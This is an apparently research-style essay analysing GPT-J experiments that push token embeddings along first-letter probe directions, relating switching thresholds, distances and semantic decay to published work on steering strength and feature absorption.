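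The nearest-direction rule needs no forward passes, so Watkins and Bloom could test it in steps of 0.1. They started with the 46,275 tokens for which it gives the right letter at k = 0. The value of k at which the rule failed ranged from 0.1 to 8.2, with a mean of 1.14. The histogram of these values had a similar shape to GPT-J's but was about a quarter as wide. Watkins and Bloom took the resemblance as evidence that similarities to the first-letter directions are a major factor in how GPT-J finds the letter. But the two histograms could also look alike because both use k as their scale.

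### The same k, different distances

Write a for the token's component along its own first-letter direction, a = x·w / ‖w‖, and suppose that it is positive. Pushback then moves the embedding a distance

d = k·a

and leaves it with a component of a − d. At k = 5, a token with a component of 0.2 moves 1.0, which is as far as a typical token lies from the centroid. A token with a component of 0.05 moves only 0.25. The first token ends up with a component of −0.8 and the second with −0.2, so a comparison at equal k subjects them to very different pushes.

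Suppose that GPT-J gave up the first letter at the same distance D for every token. The threshold would then be

k* = D / a

Doubling a token's first-letter component a would halve its threshold k*, and a plot of log k* against log a would be a straight line with slope −1. The tokens with the weakest first-letter component would look the most resistant. On this account, " contact" could keep its letter beyond k = 29 because each unit of k hardly moves it.

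Other simple hypotheses predict different curves. If GPT-J switched whenever the component reached some fixed negative value −p, the threshold would be 1 + p/a, which approaches 1 for tokens with large components. If only the ratio of the new component to the old one mattered, every token would switch at the same k. Watkins and Bloom don't report a plot of thresholds against components, though they could have made one without running GPT-J again, since the components can be computed from the embedding table and the probes.

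Their experiment on adding letters comes closest to testing a fixed distance. They took 100 tokens, chose three new letters at random for each, and pushed the token's embedding a set distance along each new letter's direction. A push of 0.30 almost never made GPT-J answer with the new letter, 0.61 usually did, and 1.21 almost always did.

The first version of this experiment multiplied each probe's weight vector by 0.005 without adjusting for its length, so some pushes were longer than others. It failed in 18 of 300 trials, and 16 of these involved Q, X, Y or Z, which have the shortest weight vectors. The push towards X was only about 0.43. Giving all the pushes a length of 0.61 raised the success rate from 94 to 98 per cent. The distance needed to install a new letter therefore lay between 0.30 and 0.61 for most tokens, a much narrower range than the thresholds in k. The distances for removing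 a letter could still vary more, because adding a direction raises the score of a chosen rival letter, whereas pushback lowers the correct letter's score until some rival overtakes it.

Taking 0.6 as a trial value for D shows what a fixed distance would require of the tokens whose thresholds Watkins and Bloom list.

| Token | First wrong answer at | Switching point lies between | Component along w if D = 0.6 |
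|---|---|---|---|
| " hatred", " Missile" | k = 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| " neg" | k = 5 | 2 and 5 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| " racial", "Growing" | k = 8 | 5 and 8 | 0.075 to 0.12 |
| " administration" | k = 11 | 8 and 11 | 0.055 to 0.075 |
| "write", "han" | k = 14 | 11 and 14 | 0.043 to 0.055 |
| " car", " losing" | k = 17 | 14 and 17 | 0.035 to 0.043 |
| " contact" | none tested | above 29 | below 0.021 |

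For an embedding of length 2, a component of 0.30 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.15. Watkins and Bloom call the similarities generally negligible, so 0.15 looks high, and " hatred" probably switches after a push shorter than 0.6. The values in the lower rows are more plausible. The published results don't rule out that " contact" is an ordinary token with a small component.

The same arithmetic applies to the nearest-direction rule. If the 26 directions are perpendicular, pushback lowers only the correct letter's component, and the rule fails when this drops below the runner-up's component, a₂. That happens at

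d = a − a₂, or k = 1 − a₂/a

A threshold of 8.2 would mean that the runner-up is about seven times as far below zero as the correct letter is above it. Such a token has hardly any component along its own letter's direction. It would also have a very high threshold for GPT-J if GPT-J switched letters at a fixed distance. Small components therefore stretch both distributions to the right even if GPT-J doesn't compare similarities, so the matching shapes are weaker evidence for a shared method than Watkins and Bloom suggest.

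### Margin and slope

For the nearest-direction rule, the switching distance is exactly the correct letter's lead divided by the rate at which the push reduces that lead. The same calculation gives a first approximation for GPT-J. Let the margin M be the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the other 25 letters, with the original embedding in the prompt. Let g be the slope, the amount by which the margin falls per unit of distance as the embedding starts to move away from w. If the slope stayed constant, the margin after a push of length d would be M − g·d, and the answer would change at

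d* ≈ M / g, or k* ≈ M / (g·a)

A token can therefore have a high threshold for three separate reasons. The following values are invented, with margins in logits.

| Margin M | Slope g | Component a | Switching distance | Threshold k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 12 |

The tokens in the second and fourth rows have the same threshold for different reasons. In the second row, each unit of k moves the embedding very little. In the fourth, the embedding moves a long way, but the direction has little influence on the answer. Only the fourth token keeps its letter when its embedding is pushed far.

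As long as the margin is linear, the component along w contributes g·a to it, or 1/k* of the total. If the whole margin came from that component, every token would switch at k = 1. A threshold of 5 means that the component supplies a fifth of the margin. For "write" the share would be around 8 per cent, and for " contact" less than 3.5 per cent. On this reading, most of a typical token's margin in GPT-J comes from something other than the probe's direction.

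These shares are accurate only if the slope is constant. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that any continuous function looks linear over a short enough distance (strictly, it must also be smooth). Success with small pushes therefore does not show that a feature stays linear over long ones. By k = 5, the token with a component of 0.2 has moved as far as a typical token lies from the centroid, which is far enough that the slope could change.

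One known source of curvature is layer normalisation. Ignoring its learned scaling and the subtraction of the average, the component along w after the first normalisation is

64 (a − d) / √(P² + (a − d)²)

where P is the length of the perpendicular part, about 2 for a GPT-J embedding. When a − d is near zero, each additional unit of distance lowers this value by 32. When a − d has reached −2, another unit lowers it by only about 11. Long pushes have diminishing returns, so M/g underestimates the switching distance of the most resistant tokens. An activation plateau, a range over which later activations barely change before a sharp jump, would cause the opposite error. The slope at the start would be almost flat, and M/g would come out far too large.

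The letter with the second-highest logit at the start may not be the one that replaces the correct letter, because the push changes each letter's gap at a different rate. Suppose "A" starts 4 logits behind the correct letter and gains 5 per unit of distance, while "R" starts 6 behind and gains 12. "R" draws level at a distance of 0.5, before "A" would at 0.8. Something like this may have happened with " car", which went straight from "C" to "R". If no other letter gains on the correct one, the approximation predicts that the answer never changes.

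Watkins and Bloom's data do not include margins or slopes. Two forward passes per token, one with the original embedding and one after a very short push, would give estimates of both. One could then test how well M/(g·a) predicts the measured threshold, and whether resistant tokens have large margins, shallow slopes or small components.

### Where resistant tokens could keep their letter

If some tokens do tolerate long pushes, GPT-J must have another way to identify their first letter. The embedding may encode the letter along several directions. Watkins and Bloom report that linear probes can also detect, with varying success, a token's second and third letters, its first two or first three letters together, and its length. A direction for tokens that begin with "co" would also imply an initial "C". Pushing " contact" away from the C direction would reduce its component along the "co" direction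 only to the extent that the two directions overlap, and GPT-J could still use the rest.

This fits the general result that reversing one component leaves most answers intact, but it doesn't explain why " contact" is more resistant than " car". Watkins and Bloom did not compare how much letter information the two tokens have along other directions. Pushing " contact" away from several relevant directions together would be a direct test. The second "C" in " contact", its sixth letter, may also contribute, because the experiment doesn't count a switch to that letter as a change. This probably matters little, since wrong answers favour early letters, but it could affect any token that repeats its first letter.

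#### Features that absorb the letter

The letter might instead belong to a feature specific to one word. *A is for Absorption* describes something similar in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it calls feature absorption. Fully describing " short" would take two latents, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". But training penalises active latents, and "short" always begins with "S", so the SAE includes the S direction in the "short" latent and leaves the "starts with S" latent inactive for that word.

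A small simulation shows how this happens. The experimenters gave four invented features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents on their sums. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. They then made the second feature occur only with the first. The second latent contained both directions, and the first latent stopped responding whenever the second feature was present.

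The experiments on Gemma-2-2B used first-letter prompts similar to those used with GPT-J. One latent in the third layer tracked an initial "S" with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not respond to " short". The latent for "short" had about a fifth of the general latent's cosine similarity with the S probe, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. The paper reports this absorption in every SAE it tested on a language model, including hundreds of publicly available ones for Gemma-2-2B and others trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active latents.

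Absorption of the "C" into a latent specific to " contact" may not explain why the token keeps its letter. Absorption concerns how an SAE divides an activation among its latents, and the activation itself need not be unusual. The activation for " short" still contained the S direction, and the linear probe still classified it correctly. Nearly all of the "short" latent's effect on the answer also came from that direction. A push along the S direction should therefore have worked about as well on " short" as on other words.

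A word-specific feature would explain a token's resistance only if the model could read the letter from the feature without using the feature's component along the probe direction. The method in *A is for Absorption* was not designed to find such features. It counts a latent as absorbing the letter only if its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and switching it off has a much larger effect than switching off any other latent. The study therefore neither supports nor rules out the kind of feature needed to explain why " contact" keeps its letter.

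#### Layers that rebuild the spelling

Later layers could also recognise the token as a whole and retrieve its spelling. Even a reflected embedding is very close to the original. If an embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with w, its reflection has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original. At k = 5 the embedding has moved a distance of 0.5, while two typical tokens are about 1.4 apart. A layer that can identify the token would probably still spell it correctly after such a push.

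Hiraoka and Inui tested spelling on between 6,130 tokens (for Amber-6.7B) and 47,833 tokens (for Gemma-7B). After three worked examples in the prompt, each model had to write a token's letters separated by spaces. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 per cent of the time. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4 per cent of its tokens correctly, while Amber spelled 58.9 per cent correctly.

The accuracy of Hiraoka and Inui's probes jumps partway through the network. This jump, which they call a "breakthrough", is evidence that models work out much of the spelling as they process the input, but it has limited relevance to first letters. The researchers located it using only the second and later letters, and they read the activations just before the letter the model had to produce. The prompt already contained the preceding letters at that point, which makes the next one easier to guess. Hiraoka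 and Inui conclude that the models take the first letter from the embedding.

Amber is an exception that supports the idea that later layers rebuild spelling information. Probes of its embeddings did poorly even on the first letter, although the model gave that letter correctly in more than 94 per cent of cases. Unless the probes missed information in the embedding, later layers must have supplied the letter. Hiraoka and Inui also looked for the neurons that contribute most to each answer, counting a neuron if it was among the top 1 per cent for at least three quarters of 1,000 sampled tokens. For the first letter, these neurons were most common in the middle layers, whereas for later letters they clustered near the final layers. The middle layers therefore help produce the first letter, but they might only be converting information from the embedding into an answer.

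Any rebuilding of the letter at the token's own position has to happen before the model copies the letter elsewhere. *A is for Absorption* reports that in Gemma-2-2B, attention copies the letter from the token's position to the final position at around layer 18 of 26, and that switching off latents at the token's position after that has little effect. Rebuilding could therefore take place over most of the network's layers. One way to test for it in GPT-J would be to push the embedding and then read the letter with a new probe after each layer. If later layers rebuilt the letter, the evidence for the original letter would be weak at first and become stronger with depth.

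GPT-J cannot rely only on recalling the whole spelling. It answers wrongly for a quarter of tokens after reflection, when the embedding should still be easy to recognise, so its answers for these tokens must depend more directly on the first-letter component. Recall is more plausible for the tokens with high thresholds. If GPT-J does use recall for them, they should keep their letter for about as long as it can still recognise the word.

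### Variation in other steering experiments

Researchers find similar differences when they steer models, which means adding a feature direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering experiments intervene in a different place from pushback and measure different things, but their results help show which explanations for the spread among tokens are plausible.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured a counterpart to the switching threshold for SAE latents. They selected latents linked to harmful requests that also affected the model's output. They added each latent's direction to the residual stream, with coefficients from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, that coefficient was 2 for 23 of the 100 latents, 3 for 39, 5 for 25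 and 10 for one. None of the coefficients tested produced this increase for the other 12.

Latents with many close neighbours tended to need a smaller coefficient. Khan and colleagues measured crowding as a latent's average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest latents in the same SAE, and compared it with the critical coefficient using rank correlation, which is −1 when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. The correlations below exclude latents that never reached the threshold.

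| Model and layer | Latents | Rank correlation between crowding and critical coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0 |

The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in rank, and crowding hardly predicted the size of the coefficient. The relation also disappeared in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. Khan and colleagues scaled their coefficients to the size of the activations, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard there as in layer 22, and the output often became incoherent. Their coefficient, like k, can therefore be compared between cases only after it is converted into a distance.

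Khan and colleagues attribute the effect of crowding to overlap between directions. A push along one latent also moves the activation along its neighbours, and if these promote refusal too, they add to the effect. In the first-order account, such neighbours make the slope steeper. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents had an average similarity of 0.129 with a general refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of the other latents. This comparison is weaker support than it seems, because the general direction was the average of the selected latents' own directions, and latents in a crowded part of that selection would almost automatically have neighbours close to the average.

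One check by Khan and colleagues comes close to testing the first-order account. All latents start from the same refusal rate and have to raise it by the same ten points, so the account predicts that the critical coefficient depends only on the slope. The check compared how much each latent changed the refusal rate at a coefficient of 1 with that latent's critical coefficient. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with a larger SAE, the correlation was only −0.34, weaker than the −0.44 for crowding, so the early response was a poor predictor of the critical coefficient. Part of the reason may be that a refusal rate over 100 prompts is a coarse measure. A small push can bring many prompts closer to refusal without changing any answer, and this would show up in the logits but not in the refusal rate.

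In GPT-J, thresholds might similarly differ between the 26 first-letter directions. A direction that overlaps with those of other letters might raise or lower the scores of several rival letters at once. These differences could account for some of the spread in thresholds, but Watkins and Bloom don't break down the thresholds by letter.

Tan and colleagues looked at differences between inputs. To make a steering vector for a trait, such as a preference for short-term rewards, they subtracted the model's activations for answers without the trait from those for answers with it, and averaged the differences over many multiple-choice questions. They then added the vector with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer with the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a straight line to these values and called its slope steerability. Steerability corresponds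 to g, except that they fitted it over a range of pushes.

Across 40 datasets, steerability varied widely between questions. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Every question in a dataset received the same vector and the same multipliers, so the variation cannot come from unequal pushes like those k produces. Converting GPT-J's thresholds into distances would therefore probably reduce their spread but not eliminate it.

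Some of the variation was unrelated to the trait. Tan and colleagues had balanced their data so that the answer with the trait was "A" as often as "B", but the vectors often worked much better when that answer was one letter than when it was the other. Which letter worked better varied by dataset. The first-letter prompt could have a similar bias. If GPT-J is more likely to produce some letters than others in that position, tokens that begin with those letters would start with a larger margin and have higher thresholds, whatever their embeddings contain.

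Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and the average steerability of the datasets had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models. The correlation fell to 0.59 when they added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. These are correlations between dataset averages, so they don't show whether the same individual questions are hard to steer in both models, or whether " contact" would be a resistant token in a model other than GPT-J.

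Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues built steering vectors with seven types of prompt in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). All seven types had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied greatly between samples and was often the opposite. Steering worked better when the activation differences that were averaged into the vector pointed in similar directions, and on datasets where activations with and without the target behaviour were further apart. Braun and colleagues infer that steering becomes unreliable when no single coherent direction represents the behaviour.

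The same could be true of first letters. If tokens beginning with "C" differ from other tokens in many ways, one probe direction will capture the letter well for some of them and poorly for others, and the latter would need a large k. One could use GPT-J's embedding table to measure how consistent these differences are for each letter, and check whether the letters with the least consistent differences also have the most scattered thresholds.

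## What changing the letter costs the token's meaning

Pushing the embedding of " hatred" away from the H direction makes GPT-J give "A" as the word's first letter. The push might have removed only the information about the first letter, or also damaged the rest of the embedding, including the word's meaning. To find out, Watkins and Bloom asked GPT-J to define words whose embeddings they had pushed. They also added new first letters to embeddings and checked whether the definitions changed.

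### Definitions after pushback

Watkins and Bloom prompted GPT-J with `A typical definition of '<token>' is`, replacing the token's embedding with the altered one. GPT-J generated 30 tokens, choosing the most probable one at each step. They did this with k set to 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and compared the results with the definition generated from the original embedding.

They ran this test on 189 of the 1,052 tokens from the pushback experiment. They report that in almost all cases the meaning survived well past the point at which GPT-J could no longer identify the first letter. Their post lists the definitions of four of these tokens in full.

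GPT-J originally defined " hatred" as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". Up to k = 10 the definition only gained a few words, although GPT-J had already stopped giving "H" as the first letter at k = 2. At k = 20 and k = 30 the definition was circular, "a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something". By k = 40 GPT-J defined the token as a person who doesn't belong to a particular group, one of several generic definitions it gives for very different words after long pushes. Watkins and Bloom call this gradual loss of meaning semantic decay.

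The decay is sometimes uneven. GPT-J defined " Missile" as a weapon fired from a tube or barrel up to k = 5, and as a weapon launched from a vehicle at k = 10. Watkins and Bloom count this change as the beginning of the drift, although the second definition is arguably better. The definition was circular at k = 20 and a generic one about group membership at k = 30. But at k = 40 it was "to throw, cast, or fling". "Missile" comes from the Latin for "throw", so this may be a trace of the original word or a coincidence. At k = 80 and k = 100, GPT-J described the sound of a bird taking flight.

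"Growing" kept its original definition up to k = 10 and "write" up to k = 20. Both definitions then became circular. "Growing" still had a recognisable definition at k = 60, "to cause to grow", but by k = 40 "write" was defined as a small, round, hard substance.

The circular definitions are also evidence about how GPT-J finds a first letter. At k = 20 it can still produce the word "hatred" in a definition, although its first-letter answer has been wrong since k = 2. Producing the word doesn't require its spelling, because " hatred" is a single entry in the vocabulary, but GPT-J must still have identified the word. If it normally answered the first-letter prompt by identifying the word and recalling its spelling, it should still have answered "H". The same holds for the other three tokens. Recall could still matter if GPT-J identifies the altered words too late in the network to retrieve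 their spelling, or for resistant tokens such as " contact", which this test did not include.

### The margin between letter and meaning

The table below compares the value of k at which each token lost its letter with the value at which its definition was no longer clearly connected to the word. It gives each value as a range between two tested values.

| Token | Letter lost at k between | Meaning lost at k between | Meaning lasted how many times as far |
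|---|---|---|---|
| " hatred" | 1 and 2 | 30 and 40 | 15 to 40 |
| " Missile" | 1 and 2 | 20 and 30 | 10 to 30 |
| "Growing" | 5 and 8 | 60 and 80 | 7.5 to 16 |
| "write" | 11 and 14 | 30 and 40 | 2.1 to 3.6 |

The ratios in the last column are easier to compare between tokens than k itself. The same k corresponds to different distances for different tokens, because the distance also depends on the token's component along its first-letter direction. Dividing one value of k by another for the same token cancels that component and leaves a ratio of distances.

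If every token lost its letter at one fixed distance and its meaning at another, the ratios would all be equal. The ratios for " hatred" and "write" are far from overlapping, so at least one of the two distances must differ between these words. A small component along the W direction therefore can't fully explain why "write" kept its letter through such a long push, unless "write" also lost its meaning after an unusually short one. The range of pushes that change the letter but keep the meaning was also much narrower for "write" than for " hatred".

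Watkins and Bloom's selection of the 189 tokens limits how far the result generalizes. Each token had to be a whole English word, not a fragment, a name or an abbreviation. GPT-J had to give its first letter correctly before the push, and the first wrong answer had to be the word's second letter. The whole-word condition is unavoidable, since a fragment such as "han" has no definition to lose. But the condition on the wrong answer probably makes the result look better than it would for all words. It excludes " losing", for which GPT-J switched to a letter that isn't in the word, and such answers may indicate wider damage to the embedding. It also excludes " contact", which never lost its "C". Resistant tokens are the most likely to need a push that destroys their meaning, if their embeddings do move far.

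Watkins and Bloom judged the definitions by reading them and don't say how many of the 189 words kept their meaning at each k. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) describes a test for BERT with a clearer criterion. The experimenters start with an input vector that stands for a word in one sense and move it in ten random directions, increasing the cosine distance in steps of 0.2. BERT then fills in a blank, and they count how many of its five most probable words still fit the original sense. Such a count could also detect a partial loss of meaning, whereas GPT-J's definition changes only when a different word becomes the most probable one.

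The length of the definitions also hides some of the damage to the token's meaning, because once GPT-J has written "a weapon that is", it can complete the sentence partly from those words. The opening words are therefore the best evidence of what GPT-J still gets from the embedding.

### Adding a different first letter

In the first version of the letter-adding experiment, the push towards a new first letter L was a fixed multiple of that letter's probe vector:

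x* = x + 0.005 · w_L

As mentioned earlier, 16 of the 18 failures in 300 trials involved Q, X, Y or Z, the letters with the shortest probe vectors.

A probe vector's length affects only the probe's own score, and GPT-J never uses the probe. Watkins and Bloom multiplied every vector by 0.005, so irrelevant differences in the vectors' lengths carried over to their pushes. Their figures imply that the push towards S or B was about 0.66 long, 50% longer than the push towards X.

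The vectors for rare letters are probably short because of how the probes were trained. Training lengthens a probe vector only while doing so improves the predictions, and for a letter with few tokens the improvement is small. GPT-J may still respond to these letters as readily as to others. If all letters were equally likely to be drawn, about 48 of the 300 trials involved Q, X, Y or Z, and about two thirds of those succeeded despite the shorter push.

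Making the pushes equal raised the success rate only to 98 per cent, so unequal lengths explain most of the failures, but not all. For example, adding E to " body" failed in the first version, even though the E vector is about average in length and the push was already about 0.61.

### How the trade-off depends on distance

Watkins and Bloom also asked GPT-J to define the words with added letters. In the first version of the experiment, the results varied considerably by word. GPT-J accepted D, W and L as first letters of "bit" and still defined it as a unit of information each time. It also accepted V, W and R for "artisan", but all three definitions were poor. With V, for example, it defined an artisan as someone who lives in a rural area and works in the fields.

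They then equalised the probe vectors and compared three lengths of push. The last column of the table gives the expected distance from the centroid for a typical token.

| Length of push | New first letter given | Definitions | Expected distance from centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | almost never | mostly as good as the original | 1.04 |
| 0.61 | usually | some decay | 1.17 |
| 1.21 | almost always | widespread decay | 1.57 |

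The expected distances follow from Pythagoras' theorem. A typical embedding lies about 1 from the centroid. The line from the centroid to the embedding is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the push, as most pairs of directions are in 4,096 dimensions. After a push of length t, the distance is therefore about

√(1² + t²)

This agrees well with the distances that Watkins and Bloom measured. They report a range of about 1.5 to 1.7 for the longest push, and their six examples range from 1.535 to 1.614 and average 1.57. Based on these distances, the six embeddings would have started between 0.94 and 1.07 from the centroid, which is normal for GPT-J's tokens.

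Because the formula squares t, short pushes hardly change the distance from the centroid. A push of 0.30 increases it by only 4 per cent, so the embedding stays among those of ordinary tokens. A push of 0.61 moves it further out than about 99 per cent of tokens, and a push of 1.21 moves it beyond all of them, since the most distant token is 1.31 from the centroid. The longest push is also longer than the difference between the token's original embedding and the average embedding, which has a length of about 1.

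Watkins and Bloom conclude that distance from the centroid is the key factor in semantic decay. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because distance and the length of the push increase together. One could separate them by moving the pushed embedding straight back towards the centroid until its distance is 1 again. If the definition recovered, distance would be the likelier cause; otherwise, the change of direction would be.

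Removing a letter seems to do less damage than adding one, probably because the word's other letters already have some support in the embedding, while an added letter usually starts with none. Removal may therefore need a shorter push. But Watkins and Bloom don't give the distances for their pushback definitions, so we can't compare the two operations at equal distances.

### A theory of steering strength

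Researchers have found a similar trade-off in steering experiments, most of which change activations in later layers instead of token embeddings. The experimenter adds αv to the residual stream, where α is the steering strength and v is the average activation with a concept, such as joy, minus the average without it.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse what happens as α increases. They replace the transformer with a much simpler model, which has one freely adjustable vector for each context and a linear map from that vector to the logits. They also assume that training has reproduced the next-token probabilities in the data exactly. Steering this model changes the probability of a token z from p₀(z) to

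p_α(z) = p₀(z) e^{αM(z)} / Σ_y p₀(y) e^{αM(y)}

M(z) is the average log probability of z after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. Tokens typical of the concept have a high M. The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A token's probability rises with α as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering raises this average by shifting probability towards tokens with a high M. Once the average exceeds a token's own M, increasing α further lowers that token's probability.

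| α | "happy" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | All other tokens (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 1 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 19.8% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 73.6% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 99.5% | under 0.1% |

As α increases, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls, while the combined probability of "happy" and "ecstatic" follows an S-shaped curve from 10 per cent to almost 100. At α = 5 the concept is as strong as it can be, but the model can write almost nothing but "ecstatic".

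The theory also gives the cost of a small push. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. Near α = 0, the cross-entropy rises by about

½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. The formula has no term proportional to α, so a very small push costs almost nothing. The concept's probability, by contrast, starts to rise roughly in proportion to α. Doubling a small α therefore about doubles the gain but quadruples the cost.

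The simplified model leaves out layer normalisation and everything later layers do with the steered vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. The cross-entropy had the predicted U shape around α = 0 in all the models. The curves for concept probability were mostly S-shaped, except where a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the output degenerated.

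A separate proof covers real transformers when α is very large. Layer normalisation bounds the contributions of later layers while αv keeps growing, so the logits eventually depend only on the direction of v and not on the prompt. The proof assumes steering at every position in the prompt, but Watkins and Bloom altered a single embedding, so the rest of their prompt continued to influence the output. This may be why GPT-J still wrote something in the form of a dictionary definition at k = 100.

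Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding α⋆, the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for example by concentrating on a few tokens or no longer depending on the prompt. The next step is to find the strength between 0 and α⋆ that expresses the concept most while keeping the cross-entropy below a chosen limit. The theory gives no formula for α⋆, so finding it takes experiments. In the letter-adding experiment, the best length by this standard would be near 0.61 if some damage to the definitions is acceptable. If no damage is acceptable, there may be no length that works for most tokens.

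### Measurements in later layers

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B appears to contradict the S-shaped curve. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered the model's fifteenth layer towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and the personas of pirates and famous scientists. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. The target trait strengthened up to a low or moderate coefficient, then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell sharply from the start and approached zero at large coefficients. Only a minority of behaviours, mostly style and formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

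Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 when Bas and Novak asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. If the steering average includes coefficients far above the best one, it overstates how much steering at a well-chosen strength reduces coherence.

The falling part of the curve may come from how Bas and Novak measured the trait. A judge can't find a pirate's voice in incoherent text, even if the model is still more likely to use pirate words. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, avoid this problem by not having the model write answers. They prepare two answers to each question, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite, and compute the probability the model assigns to each. The difference between the two log probabilities is their measure of the model's preference for the concept. The combined probability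 of both answers, converted to log-odds, is their measure of utility, the ability to give a sensible answer of either kind.

They applied this to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Preference grew in proportion to steering strength at first, then the curve bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero steering strength and declined in both directions. The utility measure is strict because a fluent answer in different words counts as a failure, but it separates a change of preference from a general loss of quality.

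Xu and colleagues propose that activations from ordinary text lie on or near a thin, possibly curved region of the space, called a manifold, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from this region. Steering moves the activation in a straight line, which eventually leaves the region. Their formulas based on this idea fit the measured curves closely, but this is only moderate support, because they chose the formula for the loss of reliability partly for convenience, and other smooth curves might fit equally well. Distance from the centroid has a similar role in Watkins and Bloom's account of semantic decay, though it is a much cruder measure of how unusual a vector is.

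Chess provides a more objective way to detect damage. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on nothing but sequences of chess moves, until 99.9 per cent of the moves it recommended were legal. They then trained linear probes to read the position of each piece from the residual stream. As in the GPT-J experiments, the probes' weight vectors served as directions for editing. The edit was

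new activation = old activation + η · ‖LN(old activation)‖ · u / ‖u‖

with u as the probe vector and η as the strength. Dividing by ‖u‖ prevents the problem that Watkins and Bloom had with Q, X, Y and Z. Davis and Sukthankar used the edit to delete the piece that the model was about to move, and measured how much probability then went to moves that would be legal without it. This measure falls both when the edit is too weak to remove the piece and when it is strong enough to disrupt the model's play.

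At a suitable strength, such as 0.3, the edit succeeded 92 per cent of the time. The suitable range was narrow, however, and it shifted during the game. Davis and Sukthankar approximate its centre at move x by

H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

which gives 0.56 for x = 1 and 0.33 for x = 3. They suspect that this is because each new token adds proportionally less to the residual stream than the tokens before it. Since they edited activations throughout the network, one can't compare their η directly with a single push to an embedding. But if the best strength shifts with the context even in a game with fixed rules, the 0.61 that worked for GPT-J's first letters may not suit other prompts.

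### A wide range at the output

One experiment on GPT-J found a much wider usable range, but it changed the embeddings in the model's separate output table. A token's logit is essentially the dot product of its output embedding and the model's final vector. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, found a direction in the output table along which a token's position is roughly proportional to the logarithm of its average probability.

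Moving a token's output embedding along this direction could make the token up to 20 times more or less probable. The tests covered ten tokens and a range of target factors. On new text of the same kind, the average error for GPT-J was 0.25 on a natural-log scale, so the actual factor was typically within about 30 per cent of the target. The probabilities of all the other tokens hardly changed relative to one another.

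The edit works over such a wide range because no layers come after the output embedding, whereas an altered input embedding passes through all 28 of GPT-J's nonlinear layers. The change in the token's logit is proportional to the length of the push, and changing the token's odds by a factor of 20 requires a logit change of only about 3 (ln 20 ≈ 3.0). The output edit also doesn't change the input table, so it affects how often GPT-J outputs a word but not how it processes that word in a prompt.

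GPT-2 uses a single table for its input and output embeddings, so the same edit also changes the embedding that the model reads. Cho and colleagues found that text from the edited GPT-2 resembled the original model's text about as closely as text generated after edits in random directions did. But comparing general text would hardly reveal damage to the meaning of one word, so a definition test on the edited tokens would be more informative.

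## What the model does with embeddings far from every token

After a token's embedding was pushed far along a first-letter direction, GPT-J gave generic definitions unrelated to the original word. *Mapping the semantic void* reports that a long enough push in any random direction also leads to the same few definitions. The most common is "a person who is a member of a group", and others describe small round objects or making a hole.

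Losing the letter and losing the meaning are therefore separate effects. Whether a push removes the letter depends on its direction, because a random push of moderate length hardly moves the embedding along any one letter direction. Random pushes do destroy the meaning if they are long enough, so that loss depends mainly on distance. Watkins's later experiments show that his initial explanation, distance from the centroid, is too simple.

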